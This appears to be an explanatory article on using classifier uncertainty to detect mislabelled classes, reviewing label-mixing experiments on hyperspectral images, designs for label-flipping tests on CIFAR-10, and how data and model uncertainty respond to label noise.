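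In practice, adding the threshold improved on standard confident learning on three of Jakubik and colleagues' four datasets. Many mislabelled images must therefore have had an entropy below the average for their observed label, so the networks were much more certain about them than a perfect fit to the label frequencies would allow. The A and B example is a guide to which images will have higher entropy, but it does not predict how high that entropy will be in a real network.

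### Which grouping can an auditor use?

An auditor who doesn't know the true classes can group examples by predicted class or by observed label. The held-out prediction is the better substitute for the true class as long as the model is accurate and most labels in each class are right. If annotators had labelled 600 of the 1,000 A images as B, the model would give every A image a probability of 0.6 for B and so predict B. All 2,000 images would then be grouped under B, with an average uncertainty of 0.34 nats. Grouping by observed label would still show the problem, with averages of 0.67 nats for A and 0.25 for B.

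Ordinary mistakes by the model also move examples between groups. Alcolea and Resano's network misclassified between 5% and 14% of the test pixels, depending on the dataset. These pixels tend to have high entropy, so they affect the averages more than their number suggests. Nearly all the predictions were correct for pixels with entropy below 0.1 nats. In the Salinas Valley dataset, the network often mistook one class for another, so grouping by prediction would count much of the first class's uncertainty towards the second.

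Grouping examples by observed label does not depend on the model's predictions, and it matches the folders that the auditor will open. However, a large class can dilute the entropy of the mislabelled examples it received. In the example, the 0.08 nats for B has a standard error of only 0.005, so it would be easy to tell from 0. But few real classes have an uncertainty of 0 even when their labels are right, and a rise of 0.08 would be hard to notice in a class that naturally overlaps with others.

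Both averages come from the same predictions, so the auditor can calculate and compare them. B averages 0 nats when examples are grouped by predicted class and 0.08 nats when they are grouped by observed label. A higher average by observed label suggests that the folder contains examples the model would assign to another class. These may be label errors or the model's mistakes, and someone has to look at them to find out which.

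If an expert labels a small sample, its examples can also be grouped by true class. With 50 such examples per class and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of a class's mean uncertainty is 0.07 nats. That is small enough to detect an uncertainty of 0.50 nats in a class that lost a fifth of its examples, but not a rise of 0.08 nats.

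## What happened when researchers deliberately mixed the labels of two classes?

In 2022 Alcolea and Resano, computer scientists at the University of Zaragoza, tested whether wrong labels raise a classifier's uncertainty about a class. They mixed the training labels of two classes in each of five image datasets. Uncertainty rose for all ten mixed classes, often by about as much as the theory predicts. But they mixed the labels completely, which is the easiest case to detect, and they already knew which classes to look at.

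### The images, the network and the mixing

Each dataset is a single hyperspectral image in which only some pixels have a label. *Three Steps Towards Reliable and Efficient Systems for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alcolea, 2022), the doctoral thesis that reprints the study, describes the scenes.

| Dataset | Scene | Classes | Labelled pixels | Pixels in the two mixed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
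| Botswana | Water and vegetation in the Okavango Delta | 14 | 3,248 | 269 and 269 |
| Indian Pines | Farmland in Indiana | 16 | 10,249 | 830 and 730 |
| Kennedy Space Center | Water and vegetation in Florida | 13 | 5,211 | 520 and 503 |
| Pavia University | Urban area in Italy | 9 | 42,776 | 3,064 and 3,682 |
| Salinas Valley | Farmland in California | 16 | 56,975 | 3,726 and 3,579 |

The classifier was a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Alcolea and Resano chose this size because it was almost as accurate as a network twice as large and trained much faster. For Pavia, the network had about 4,000 weights and was trained on about 21,000 pixels, so it had little capacity to memorise single labels. For Botswana, it had more weights than training pixels, so its size alone would not have prevented memorisation.

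The researchers used half the pixels of each class for training and half for testing. They trained the network for 50,000 epochs (complete passes through the training data) and saved a copy every 100 epochs. They kept the copies with the best accuracy on some held-back pixels, preferring those with the lowest average uncertainty. That preference may have made the uncertainties slightly lower than those of a typical training run.

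With the original labels, the networks were well calibrated on all five images, meaning that when a network gave a class a probability of 0.7, that class was correct about 70% of the time. This matters because the theory assumes that a network's probabilities match the label frequencies.

Alcolea and Resano picked two classes of similar size in each image and randomly shuffled the training labels between them. In the Botswana image, for instance, half of the training pixels labelled as class 4 belonged to class 5, and vice versa. About 50% of the labels in both classes were therefore wrong, so a label did not indicate which of the two classes a pixel belonged to. Across a whole training set, between 6% and 10% of the labels were wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered labels and compared its data uncertainty for the two classes with that of the original network.

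### How far the uncertainty rose

The table below gives the average data uncertainty (expected entropy) of each mixed class, in nats. Classes are numbered from 0, as in the study. The last column is the class's average after mixing divided by the average for the whole dataset after mixing.

| Dataset | Class | Before mixing | After mixing | Rise | After mixing, as a multiple of the dataset average |
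|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 4 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Botswana | 5 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 3.2 |
| Indian Pines | 2 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Indian Pines | 5 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.7 |
| Kennedy Space Center | 8 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| Kennedy Space Center | 11 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| Pavia University | 3 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| Pavia University | 7 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 3.5 |
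| Salinas Valley | 1 | 0.07 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 3.3 |
| Salinas Valley | 6 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.1 |

The theory predicts that completely mixing the labels of two clear classes raises the classifier's uncertainty about each by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Five of the ten rises are within 0.01 of that. The cleanest case is the Salinas class that started with no uncertainty (0.00) and ended at 0.70.

Real classes usually have some uncertainty before the mixing, and this changes the prediction a little. After complete mixing, a fitted network's entropy for a pixel is

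entropy with the two classes counted as one + (probability that the pixel belongs to either of them) × ln 2

Mixing can therefore add at most 0.69 nats. It adds less if the network was already confusing the two classes, because that confusion is part of the 0.69, or if the network had given some probability to other classes. Either could explain why class 5 in Botswana, which started at 0.53, rose by only 0.36. Alcolea and Resano do not report which classes the Botswana network confused, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

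The uncertainty of class 1 in Salinas rose by 1.05 nats, more than the 0.69 that mixing alone could add. It ended at 1.12, slightly above the entropy of an even split among three classes (ln 3, or 1.10), so the new network must have been giving a good deal of probability to classes outside the mixed pair. Yet class 6, the other class in the pair, ended at almost exactly 0.69, the entropy of an even split between two classes.

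Alcolea and Resano don't comment on this result. It might be due to chance in training, because their table shows only one network for each set of labels. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, data uncertainty should stay the same up to numerical error when someone retrains a model on the same data from a different random start. Actual estimates may vary more. Training a few more networks on the same mixed labels would show whether 1.12 is a stable result. Repeated runs on the original labels would also show how much of each rise could come from retraining alone.

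The researchers do not say how they grouped the training pixels when averaging uncertainty, but the Salinas figures suggest that they probably used the original labels. If they had used the shuffled labels, each group would have held roughly the same blend of the two true classes, and both averages would have been close to 0.91. The published averages, 1.12 and 0.70, are too far apart for that. An auditor would have only the shuffled labels, but grouping by them would have made little practical difference in this experiment, since 0.91 is still far higher than either class's uncertainty before the mixing.

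### The other classes became less certain too

Alcolea and Resano also report the average data uncertainty over all classes, which rose in every dataset. They do not state whether this average weights all classes equally or gives larger classes more weight. The share of the rise that came from the two mixed classes depends on which average they used, so the table gives both calculations.

| Dataset | Average before | Average after | Share of the rise due to the mixed classes, if every class counts equally | Share, if every pixel counts equally |
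|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 0.19 | 0.28 | 75% | 87% |
| Indian Pines | 0.29 | 0.50 | 41% | 50% |
| Kennedy Space Center | 0.19 | 0.41 | 51% | 65% |
| Pavia University | 0.15 | 0.29 | 99% | 70% |
| Salinas Valley | 0.16 | 0.34 | 61% | 63% |

These shares are approximate because the published averages have only two decimals, and Botswana's could be off by about ten percentage points. If every class counts equally, the mixed classes account for nearly all of the rise in Pavia but less than half of it in Indian Pines, where the average for the 14 correctly labelled classes must have risen from about 0.30 nats to about 0.44.

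Mixing the labels of two classes should also raise the network's uncertainty about the other classes somewhat. If a pixel from an untouched class resembles a mixed class, the network assigns some probability to the mixed class, and after the mixing it divides that probability between two classes instead of one. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase for Indian Pines. To raise the uncertainty of the other 14 classes by 0.14 nats in this way, the network would have had to give the two mixed classes about a fifth of its probability on the average pixel from those 14. That is a lot for a network that classified 86% of the test pixels correctly with the original labels. The new network may have been less confident overall, for example because the researchers saved it at a different point in training.

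A general rise in uncertainty makes the mixed classes harder for an auditor to pick out. In Indian Pines, class 2's uncertainty rose from 0.28 to 0.98 nats, 3.5 times its earlier value. But the dataset average also rose, so the class ended at only about twice the average.

### Would an auditor have found the mixed classes?

Alcolea and Resano measured the change in uncertainty for two classes they had chosen to mix. They did not try to identify the mixed classes from the uncertainties alone, so the study has no detection rate. Readers cannot calculate one either, because they did not publish the uncertainty of each untouched class after the mixing.

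As a rough estimate from the published figures, inspecting every class with more than twice the dataset's average data uncertainty would have caught both mixed classes in Botswana, Kennedy Space Center, Pavia and Salinas. It would have caught neither in Indian Pines, where class 2 was at 1.96 times the average and class 5 at 1.66. Eight out of ten is a good result, but the threshold of two is arbitrary, and the noise rate was the highest that two classes can have before most of their labels are wrong.

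The rule would also have flagged class 5 in Botswana and class 7 in Pavia before anyone changed the labels. They were already at 2.8 and 3.0 times the average, and rose to 3.2 and 3.5 times after the mixing. The researchers could see the rise because they had the original network to compare with. An auditor has only the network trained on the suspect labels, and in these two classes the multiple would have looked much the same with or without the added errors.

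An auditor who ranked the Indian Pines classes by uncertainty might well have started with a class that had only 20 labelled pixels and was not one of the mixed pair. Its predictive entropy was about 1.2 nats, which includes model uncertainty and so isn't directly comparable with the figures for the mixed classes. If data uncertainty made up about five sixths of that, as it did in the dataset as a whole, the class had roughly 1.0 nats of it, similar to the 0.98 and 0.83 of the two classes whose labels Alcolea and Resano had mixed.

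It is also possible that this class has real label errors. Alcolea and Resano did not check its labels or those of the other classes that were highly uncertain from the start. They used the five datasets as the correctly labelled baseline without verifying the labels.

### What the experiment left out

Complete mixing is the extreme case of pair flipping, and few real datasets have two classes with half their labels wrong. At a noise rate of 10%, the predicted rise is only 0.33 nats. That would stand out in the Salinas class that began at 0.00, but would be harder to see in a class that started higher. Class 5 in Botswana and class 7 in Pavia already had more than 0.33 nats before the mixing, and other correctly labelled classes may well have too. Alcolea and Resano tested no noise rates between 0% and 50%, so their study doesn't show how low the rate could go before the signal disappeared.

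They also mixed only one pair of classes per dataset, and the only reason they give for choosing each pair is that the two classes had a similar number of pixels. Mix-ups between classes that look alike should give a weaker signal, but five pairs are too few to test this, and they don't describe how similar the classes in each pair were. A better test would vary the pairs and the noise rates and repeat the training.

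The network was tiny and took a single pixel as its input, so the result may not hold for larger networks. A large image classifier may memorise the wrong labels, and then the rise could be much smaller or absent.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published a replication, although the code is public and the networks are small enough to train with little compute. Alcolea's thesis, dated September 2022, contains the same experiment with the same numbers. It proposes hardware to run Bayesian networks faster as future work, and the Zaragoza group has since worked on this. In *Aceleración de redes neuronales bayesianas en procesadores de bajo consumo RISC-V*, Pérez Pedrajas, Resano Ezcaray and Suárez Gracia (2024) made such networks run about eight times faster on a low-power processor by adding a circuit that generates random numbers. They did not test label errors.

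The group's account of what uncertainty is useful for has also changed. The abstract of the 2022 paper lists three uses: identifying unreliable predictions, detecting mislabelled data and noticing when the input has become noisier. The University of Zaragoza's *ISA extension for RISC-V architecture for probabilistic functions*, a later project page, lists the other two uses but leaves out detecting mislabelled data. The page doesn't explain the omission, which may only reflect its focus on running trained networks.

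Other researchers have run experiments that resemble parts of this one, and the closest is in Kotelevskii and Panov's *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). They swapped some labels between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trained ensembles of 20 networks, and measured how often a misclassified image had a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, this happened about 95% of the time for measures of both data uncertainty and model uncertainty. With the swapped labels, it happened 81% of the time for data uncertainty and 74% for model uncertainty. Both kinds of uncertainty had become worse at flagging mistakes, but Kotelevskii and Panov did not average uncertainty by class, so their results don't show whether the swapped classes stood out.

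Toure and Stephens tested a range of label-noise rates, which the 2022 study did not. But their random flips affected all classes equally, and they averaged uncertainty over the whole test set, so their experiment could not show whether average uncertainty per class identifies the classes with mislabelled data.

Research on satellite images has mostly linked uncertainty to a network's mistakes rather than to the labels. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Limited Data Hyperspectral Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2022), which also used the Salinas image, found that data uncertainty tended to be higher in areas the network misclassified, and that discarding the most uncertain test pixels raised accuracy.

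Three years after Alcolea and Resano's experiment, Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, still described the relationship between label noise and data uncertainty as "largely unexplored" in their field. They worked with naturally occurring label errors instead of planted ones. One of their datasets, BigEarthNet, takes its land-cover labels from a European database, and field checks had shown that the labels were less reliable for some classes, such as sparse vegetation, than for others, such as rivers and lakes. Kondylatos and colleagues could have tested class uncertainty on real errors by checking whether the classes with the least reliable labels were also the most uncertain, but they did not make that comparison. They report that inland wetlands had the highest uncertainty of any class, and they attribute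 this to the way wetlands blend into vegetation, forest and bare soil in satellite images.

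## How should a label-flipping test be designed?

In a label-flipping test, the experimenter changes some of the labels in a reliably labelled dataset, trains a classifier on the result and checks whether its uncertainty points to the classes with changed labels. The 2022 mixing experiment was one such test, but it measured only how far the uncertainty rose, so it gave no detection rate. Designing a more informative test means choosing which labels to flip, how many to flip, what to compare the corrupted runs with, and what counts as finding the right class.

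### Which labels to flip

Symmetric flipping is the easiest to set up because it needs only a noise rate. However, it makes class uncertainty look better at finding mislabelled data than it is. Its errors are scattered across the classes, so they raise the entropy more than real labelling errors, which tend to go to a few similar classes.

Scattered errors are easier for other detection methods too. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification*, tested three methods that look for individual wrong labels in aerial and satellite images. The methods did about as well on errors spread over many classes as on symmetric ones, but worse in nearly every setting when the errors went to only a few classes. Kröber and colleagues explain this by the ratio of correct labels to the most common wrong label within a class. With ten classes and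 a noise rate of 40%, that ratio is 13.5 under symmetric flipping but only 1.5 under pair flipping.

Pair flipping is more realistic, but the experimenter has to choose the pairs. Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning with randomly generated transition matrices of varying sparsity, which is the share of off-diagonal entries that are zero. At a sparsity of 0.6, 54 of the 90 possible confusions between ten classes never happen. Random matrices don't reflect which classes look alike, so a frog is as likely to be labelled a truck as a cat is to be labelled a dog. Jakubik and colleagues wrote a generator that accounts for resemblance.

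### Flips that follow the resemblance between classes

Jakubik and colleagues first train a network on the original labels. The similarity score S_kl is the average probability that this network gives class l on test images labelled k. For airplanes, the two highest scores are 0.027 for ship and 0.019 for bird.

A threshold then removes the classes that hardly resemble k. It is the average of k's scores plus one standard deviation, which comes to 0.016 for airplanes. Only ship and bird exceed it, so an airplane can only become a ship or a bird. A softmax converts the remaining scores into flipping probabilities:

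flipping probability from k to l = exp(S_kl) / (sum of exp(S_km) over all classes m above the threshold)

This gives 50.2% for ship and 49.8% for bird. Finally, they randomly pick a share of the images equal to the noise rate they want, and draw a new label for each one from the flipping probabilities of its class.

The split is almost even although ship's score is 1.4 times bird's, because a softmax depends on the difference between scores, and a difference of 0.008 barely changes the split. The scores therefore determine which wrong labels an airplane can get, but hardly affect how often it gets each one. Dividing each score by their sum would instead give 59% for ship and 41% for bird.

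At a noise rate of 20%, the generator produced a matrix for CIFAR-10 in which automobiles are labelled as trucks 20.1% of the time. The table shows five of the matrix's ten rows. The entropy values are for a perfectly fitted model on clear images, and the last column assumes that all classes are the same size.

| True class | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Predicted entropy (nats) | Share of the class's folder that is wrong |
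|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 79.9% | Truck 20.1% | 0.50 | 20% |
| Cat | 78.9% | Dog 21.1% | 0.52 | 49% |
| Frog | 79.8% | Cat 20.2% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Airplane | 80.3% | Bird 9.9%, ship 9.9% | 0.63 | 20% |
| Horse | 79.7% | Deer 7.0%, cat 6.7%, dog 6.6% | 0.73 | 0% |

To test whether uncertainty identifies a noisy class, the experimenter should apply one row of the matrix at a time and leave the other labels unchanged. Applying the whole matrix changes about a fifth of the labels in every class, so no class stands out as the noisiest. Horses would then have the highest predicted uncertainty of these five classes only because their wrong labels go to three classes instead of one or two. The "cat" folder would contain the most errors, since it receives mislabelled birds, deer, dogs, frogs and horses, yet the predicted uncertainty of cats is ordinary.

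Li and colleagues use a similar method for medical images. They train a reference classifier, count its mistakes in a confusion matrix, and pass the entries through an exponential to get the flipping probabilities. The result depends on the scale of the entries. If they are proportions, a confusion rate of 0.10 produces only 9% more flips than a rate of 0.01, so the label errors are almost symmetric. If they are counts, a class with ten more mistakes than another gets about 22,000 times as many flips, which amounts to pair flipping. Anyone who uses this method should therefore publish the resulting matrix of flipping probabilities.

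Flipping labels between similar classes is a harder test than flipping them between random pairs, because the network already confuses similar classes and their uncertainty has less room to rise. A few runs with dissimilar pairs, such as frogs and trucks, would show how much this confusion weakens the signal.

### How many labels to flip

Jakubik and colleagues chose noise rates of 5%, 10% and 20% because audits had found that up to about 10% of the labels in the test sets of popular benchmarks were wrong. In *AQuA*, a benchmark for methods that detect label errors, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) used 0%, 2%, 10% and 40%. They criticise earlier studies for corrupting more than half of the labels, sometimes as many as 80%.

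Completely mixing two classes shows whether a signal exists at all, since a method that fails there will also fail at lower noise rates. Success there is little evidence that the method works on ordinary datasets, where the noise rate and the predicted rise in uncertainty are much lower. Finding the point where the signal disappears requires testing several noise rates. Saran and colleagues swapped 15%, 30% and 50% of the labels between two of six classes of simulated DNA sequences, and each time those two classes showed the largest rise in uncertainty.

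The severity of a noise rate depends on whether it applies to one class or to the whole dataset. Flipping 20% of the labels in one of ten equal-sized classes makes 2% of all labels wrong, which is below the 3.3% average estimated in the 2021 audit of ten datasets. A rate of 20% or even 40% in a single class is therefore less extreme than it sounds.

### What to compare the corrupted runs with

Each run on flipped labels needs a matching run on the original labels, with the same data split and initial weights. Otherwise, the difference between the two runs will include random variation from retraining.

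The clean runs also show which classes were uncertain from the start. Scott and colleagues used clean runs this way when they tested whether uncertainty could identify which parties in a federated network held corrupted data. They took the parties they had corrupted in other runs and calculated how well uncertainty "detected" them in the clean runs. Any success had to come from differences that existed before the corruption. The same check works for classes. If cats rank first in the clean run, ranking first again after their labels are flipped is little evidence that the flipping caused it.

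The experimenter should set aside a test set before flipping any labels, as Saran and colleagues did. Computing entropy doesn't require correct labels, but grouping examples by true class and measuring accuracy do. Kröber and colleagues also kept the labels clean in the validation set, which researchers use to decide when to stop training. An auditor has no clean labels for this purpose, and a clean validation set may stop training before the network memorises the wrong labels. A test that imitates an audit should therefore flip labels in the validation set at the same rate as in the training set.

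Accuracy on the clean test set shows whether training worked. Saran and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy for their half-swapped data. The labels don't distinguish the two swapped classes, so a perfect model gets four classes right and half the examples in the other two, or 83% overall. Most of their networks reached 77% to 80%, but one Bayesian network reached only 67%. A network that far below the best possible accuracy may be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the flipped labels.

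Such outliers are one reason to repeat each run with several seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Scott and colleagues used three seeds, as did Kröber and colleagues, while Saran and colleagues used five and Northcutt and colleagues used ten. Each seed should change both the initial weights and which examples get wrong labels, because some images matter more than others.

Flipping 20% of the cat labels also leaves a fifth fewer correctly labelled cats, and classifiers tend to be more uncertain about small classes even when the labels are correct. Deleting the same cats instead of relabelling them would show how much of the rise in uncertainty comes from having fewer examples.

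Finally, the test should corrupt each class in turn. Suppose cats are always the most uncertain class, whatever the labels. If the test flips only cat labels, a method that flags the most uncertain class would get a perfect score without detecting the flips. If the test corrupts each class in turn in a ten-class dataset, the same method would be right one time in ten.

### What counts as success

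The most obvious outcome to measure is the rise in a class's uncertainty from the clean run to the matching corrupted run. It is sensitive because it compares each class with itself, and it suits the question of whether wrong labels affect uncertainty at all. But it overstates how useful the method is for auditing, because an auditor has no clean run to compare against.

For example, suppose that flipping 10% of the truck labels raises the uncertainty of trucks from 0.10 to 0.40 nats, while cats, whose labels are right, stay at 0.60. The experimenter can see that only the trucks changed, but an auditor who sees only the 0.40 and 0.60 would check the cats first.

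Uncertainty may also change for the classes whose labels were left alone. The table shows roughly how many times higher the median uncertainty (the standard deviation of a class's probability) was after Saran and colleagues swapped half of the labels of two classes.

| Method | Two swapped classes | Four untouched classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 90 | 9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74 | 3 |
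| Ensemble of ten networks | 28 | 12 |

Uncertainty about the swapped classes rose more than uncertainty about the others in all five seeds with every method, so the largest increases were in the right classes. But an ensemble's uncertainty about the correctly labelled classes also rose twelvefold. Saran and colleagues attribute this to the layers that all classes share, since wrong labels for two classes change the features the network uses for the other four. Anyone who compared a single untouched class with its clean run would wrongly conclude that its labels were bad.

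The rank of the corrupted class does not have this problem, because it requires only the corrupted run. The experimenter sorts the classes by uncertainty and records the position of the one with flipped labels. An auditor with time to check only three classes would want to know how often the corrupted class ranks in the top three, which would happen by chance 3 times in 10.

Some class always has the highest uncertainty, even if every label is right. Measuring false alarms therefore requires a threshold above which the auditor would inspect a class, such as twice the dataset's average uncertainty. The experimenter should set this threshold before the clean runs, then count how many classes exceed it in those runs. In corrupted runs, a class that exceeds the threshold without having lost or gained labels is also a false alarm. The class that received the wrong labels should be counted separately,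 because an auditor who inspects it will find errors.

As a partial substitute for the clean run, Saran and colleagues suggest that practitioners shuffle some labels in their own data and measure how much the uncertainty changes. This shows how strongly the model responds to additional errors, but not how many errors the dataset had to begin with.

### A complete plan for ten classes

CIFAR-10 suits a full test because its labels are fairly reliable and it has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In each corrupted run, the experimenter flips labels in only one class, towards the class with the highest similarity score. Because the flips go one way, exactly one class loses examples, and a random guess has a 1 in 10 chance of naming it. If the two classes swapped labels, there would be two right answers.

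With ten classes, five noise rates and three seeds, the plan needs 150 corrupted runs and 3 clean ones.

| Noise rate in the class | Images with flipped labels | Noise rate in the dataset | Predicted entropy of the class (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 250 | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 500 | 1% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 2% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 4% | 0.67 |

The experimenter obtains held-out predictions for each run by four-fold cross-validation, so the 153 runs require training 612 networks. Northcutt and colleagues report that cross-validation on CIFAR-10 took them about an hour, so all the runs would take a similar machine a little over six days. Repeating the 20% condition with images deleted instead of relabelled would add 30 runs.

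The test should average uncertainty by predicted class and by observed label, the groupings available to an auditor. If the method fails, averages by true class on the clean test set show whether the grouping caused the failure or there was no signal to find.

At each noise rate there are 30 corrupted runs, and guessing would pick the right class in about 3 of them. If the runs were independent, guessing would get seven or more right about 3% of the time. They are not quite independent, because a class that stands out with one seed will probably stand out with the others. A more cautious analysis averages the three seeds first and ranks the classes once for each corrupted class. Guessing would then get four or more out of ten right a little over 1% of the time.

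Three clean runs give a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. They contain 30 class averages, but a class that exceeds the threshold in one clean run will probably exceed it in the others. The corrupted runs add 1,200 averages for classes not involved in the flips. Ten clean runs would be better than three, and the extra runs would take little compute compared with the corrupted ones.

### What flipped labels cannot imitate

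Random flips are as likely to affect a sharp photograph as a blurred one, but people make more mistakes on unclear images. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) instead derives label noise from the ambiguity that image corruptions cause. It uses total variation distance to compare the resulting labels with those in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about fifty people labelled each image. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, so it is 0 if the simulated and human labels have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

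Independent label flips also do not reproduce differences between annotators, or the way several annotators may make the same mistake on the same difficult example. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates both effects by making some items inherently ambiguous and some annotators less reliable than others.

Label flipping cannot produce examples that belong to none of the available classes, because it only replaces one of those classes with another. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, saw many more such examples in a set of handwritten Roman numerals than in CIFAR-10.

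Jakubik and colleagues point out that errors already in the dataset cause a further problem. A flip may accidentally correct one of them, for example when the dataset labels a truck as an automobile and the generator changes automobile labels to truck. The experimenter then counts a correct label as an error. When a method finds one of the original errors, the experimenter counts it as a false alarm.

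These differences can make flipping tests too optimistic or too pessimistic. When the wrong labels are concentrated in unclear images, the class average rises less than it would after random flips. However, individual errors of this kind can be easier to find than random flips. Kuan and Mueller measured how often a mislabelled image had a higher entropy than a correctly labelled one, where guessing gives 0.50. On CIFAR-10 with artificial errors, the figure was 0.35. On the same photographs with errors by human annotators, it was 0.76 for labels chosen by majority vote and 0.64 for a noisier set, probably because the annotators made their mistakes on images that were also difficult for the network.

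### Testing on errors that people really made

The human labels in that comparison come from CIFAR-10N, in which three crowd workers relabelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Pickler and colleagues report that 9.01% of the labels are wrong by majority vote, and 40.21% are wrong if a single wrong answer makes the label wrong. The original CIFAR-10 labels serve as the truth, so an experimenter can train a clean run on them and measure the rise in each class, as with flipped labels.

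The outcome measure has to be different because all ten classes contain errors at once, so no single class is the right answer. The natural measure is the rank correlation between the classes' uncertainties and their noise rates. With only ten classes, the correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Kröber and colleagues used artificial errors that could serve as an intermediate step. They drew a separate noise rate for each class around a common target, so the rates differ between classes as they do in real data, but the experimenter knows every rate.

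Most datasets have no second set of labels, so someone has to check the existing ones. Goswami and colleagues note that experts usually see only the examples that a method has flagged, so they can count how many flags are right but not how many errors the method missed. Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet's training set and found some kind of problem in 58%, but this check could not measure how many unflagged images had problems. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) also counts misses on real data, by comparing its detector's flags with errors that people found when they reviewed the dataset.

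To test whether class uncertainty helps find mislabelled data, reviewers would have to check a random sample from every class, including those with low uncertainty. With 100 images per class, or 1,000 for ten classes, an estimated noise rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is just small enough to distinguish it from a rate of 20%.

The reviewers' verdicts may also be wrong. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* uses a reference panel's judgement of Wikipedia comments in place of the true labels, which are unknown. If reviewers define a class differently from the original annotators, the measured noise rate includes that disagreement, so a class can appear full of errors even though its annotators followed their instructions.

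## Do wrong labels show up as noise in the data or as doubt in the model?

Alcolea and Resano reported only data uncertainty when they mixed the labels of two classes, so their experiment can't show whether wrong labels also raise model uncertainty, the disagreement among a network's repeated predictions. In theory, wrong labels should hardly affect it. A class with high data uncertainty would then have bad labels or overlap with another class, while a class with high model uncertainty would have too few examples. In experiments, wrong labels do raise data uncertainty, but in some of them model uncertainty rises too.

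### What theory expects

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating data and model uncertainty, describes data uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even if you knew the exact probability of every label for a given input. Those probabilities include label noise, so it should count as data uncertainty however many examples there are.

Suppose a learner can't tell one donkey photograph from another. The only possible labels are "donkey" and "horse", and the learner starts out treating every probability of "donkey" as equally plausible. Bayes' rule gives its uncertainty, in nats, after it has seen some labels.

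| Donkey photographs | Labels | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All "donkey" | 0.051 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 20 "horse" | 0.504 | 0.0049 |
| 10 | All "donkey" | 0.252 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 2 "horse" | 0.523 | 0.039 |

With 100 photographs, the wrong labels raise data uncertainty tenfold and model uncertainty by less than a fifth. With only ten, model uncertainty is about eight times as high, whether or not the labels are right. Ten correctly labelled donkeys also have five times the data uncertainty of a hundred correctly labelled ones, because ten labels are too few to rule out that some donkeys are labelled as something else. A small class can therefore have high data uncertainty without any label errors.

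### Tests that changed the labels

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, randomly changed between 1% and 75% of the labels in an artificial dataset with two features and four classes. They trained a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, and an ensemble of ten small neural networks. As they changed more labels, data uncertainty rose in both models, though only moderately in the forest. Model uncertainty stayed very low in the networks and rose slightly in the forest.

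The flat result for the networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because model uncertainty was also low in cases where it should have been high. An ensemble trained on 1% of the MNIST digits had a model uncertainty of 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures disagreement between predictions, not ignorance, so ten networks that have learned little but make similar predictions get a low score.

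De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, propose a stricter criterion. Each estimate should rise with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure (consistency) and should not respond to the other kind (orthogonality). Consistency alone is too easy to satisfy. Predictive entropy, for example, is the sum of both kinds, so it rises with each of them but doesn't separate them. De Jong and colleagues also reject an older test that counted a strong correlation between the two estimates across images as a failure, because some images may be both ambiguous and unfamiliar, and both estimates should then be high.

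To test orthogonality, they shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples in steps of ten percentage points, and calculated the correlation between each estimate and the resulting loss of accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the estimate rose linearly with the errors, and 0 means no linear relationship. The table gives the results for two of the four methods they tried.

| Dataset | Method | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
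|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ensemble of ten | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Wine (chemical measurements) | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.94 | −0.87 |
| Wine | Ensemble of ten | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Brain recordings | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.98 | 0.95 |
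| Brain recordings | Ensemble of ten | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Data uncertainty correlated closely with the amount of label noise on every dataset. Model uncertainty correlated loosely with it on the two image datasets, and almost as closely as data uncertainty on the brain recordings, a small dataset with noisy signals. These correlations measure how steadily uncertainty rose with noise, not how much, so a tiny but steady increase also scores close to 1. The noise rates tested also went far beyond what an auditor is likely to meet.

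De Jong and colleagues tried a second way of separating the two kinds of uncertainty, in which the network learns to predict the variance of its own raw scores. This worked worse, because its model uncertainty correlated with label noise at 0.73 or higher in every case.

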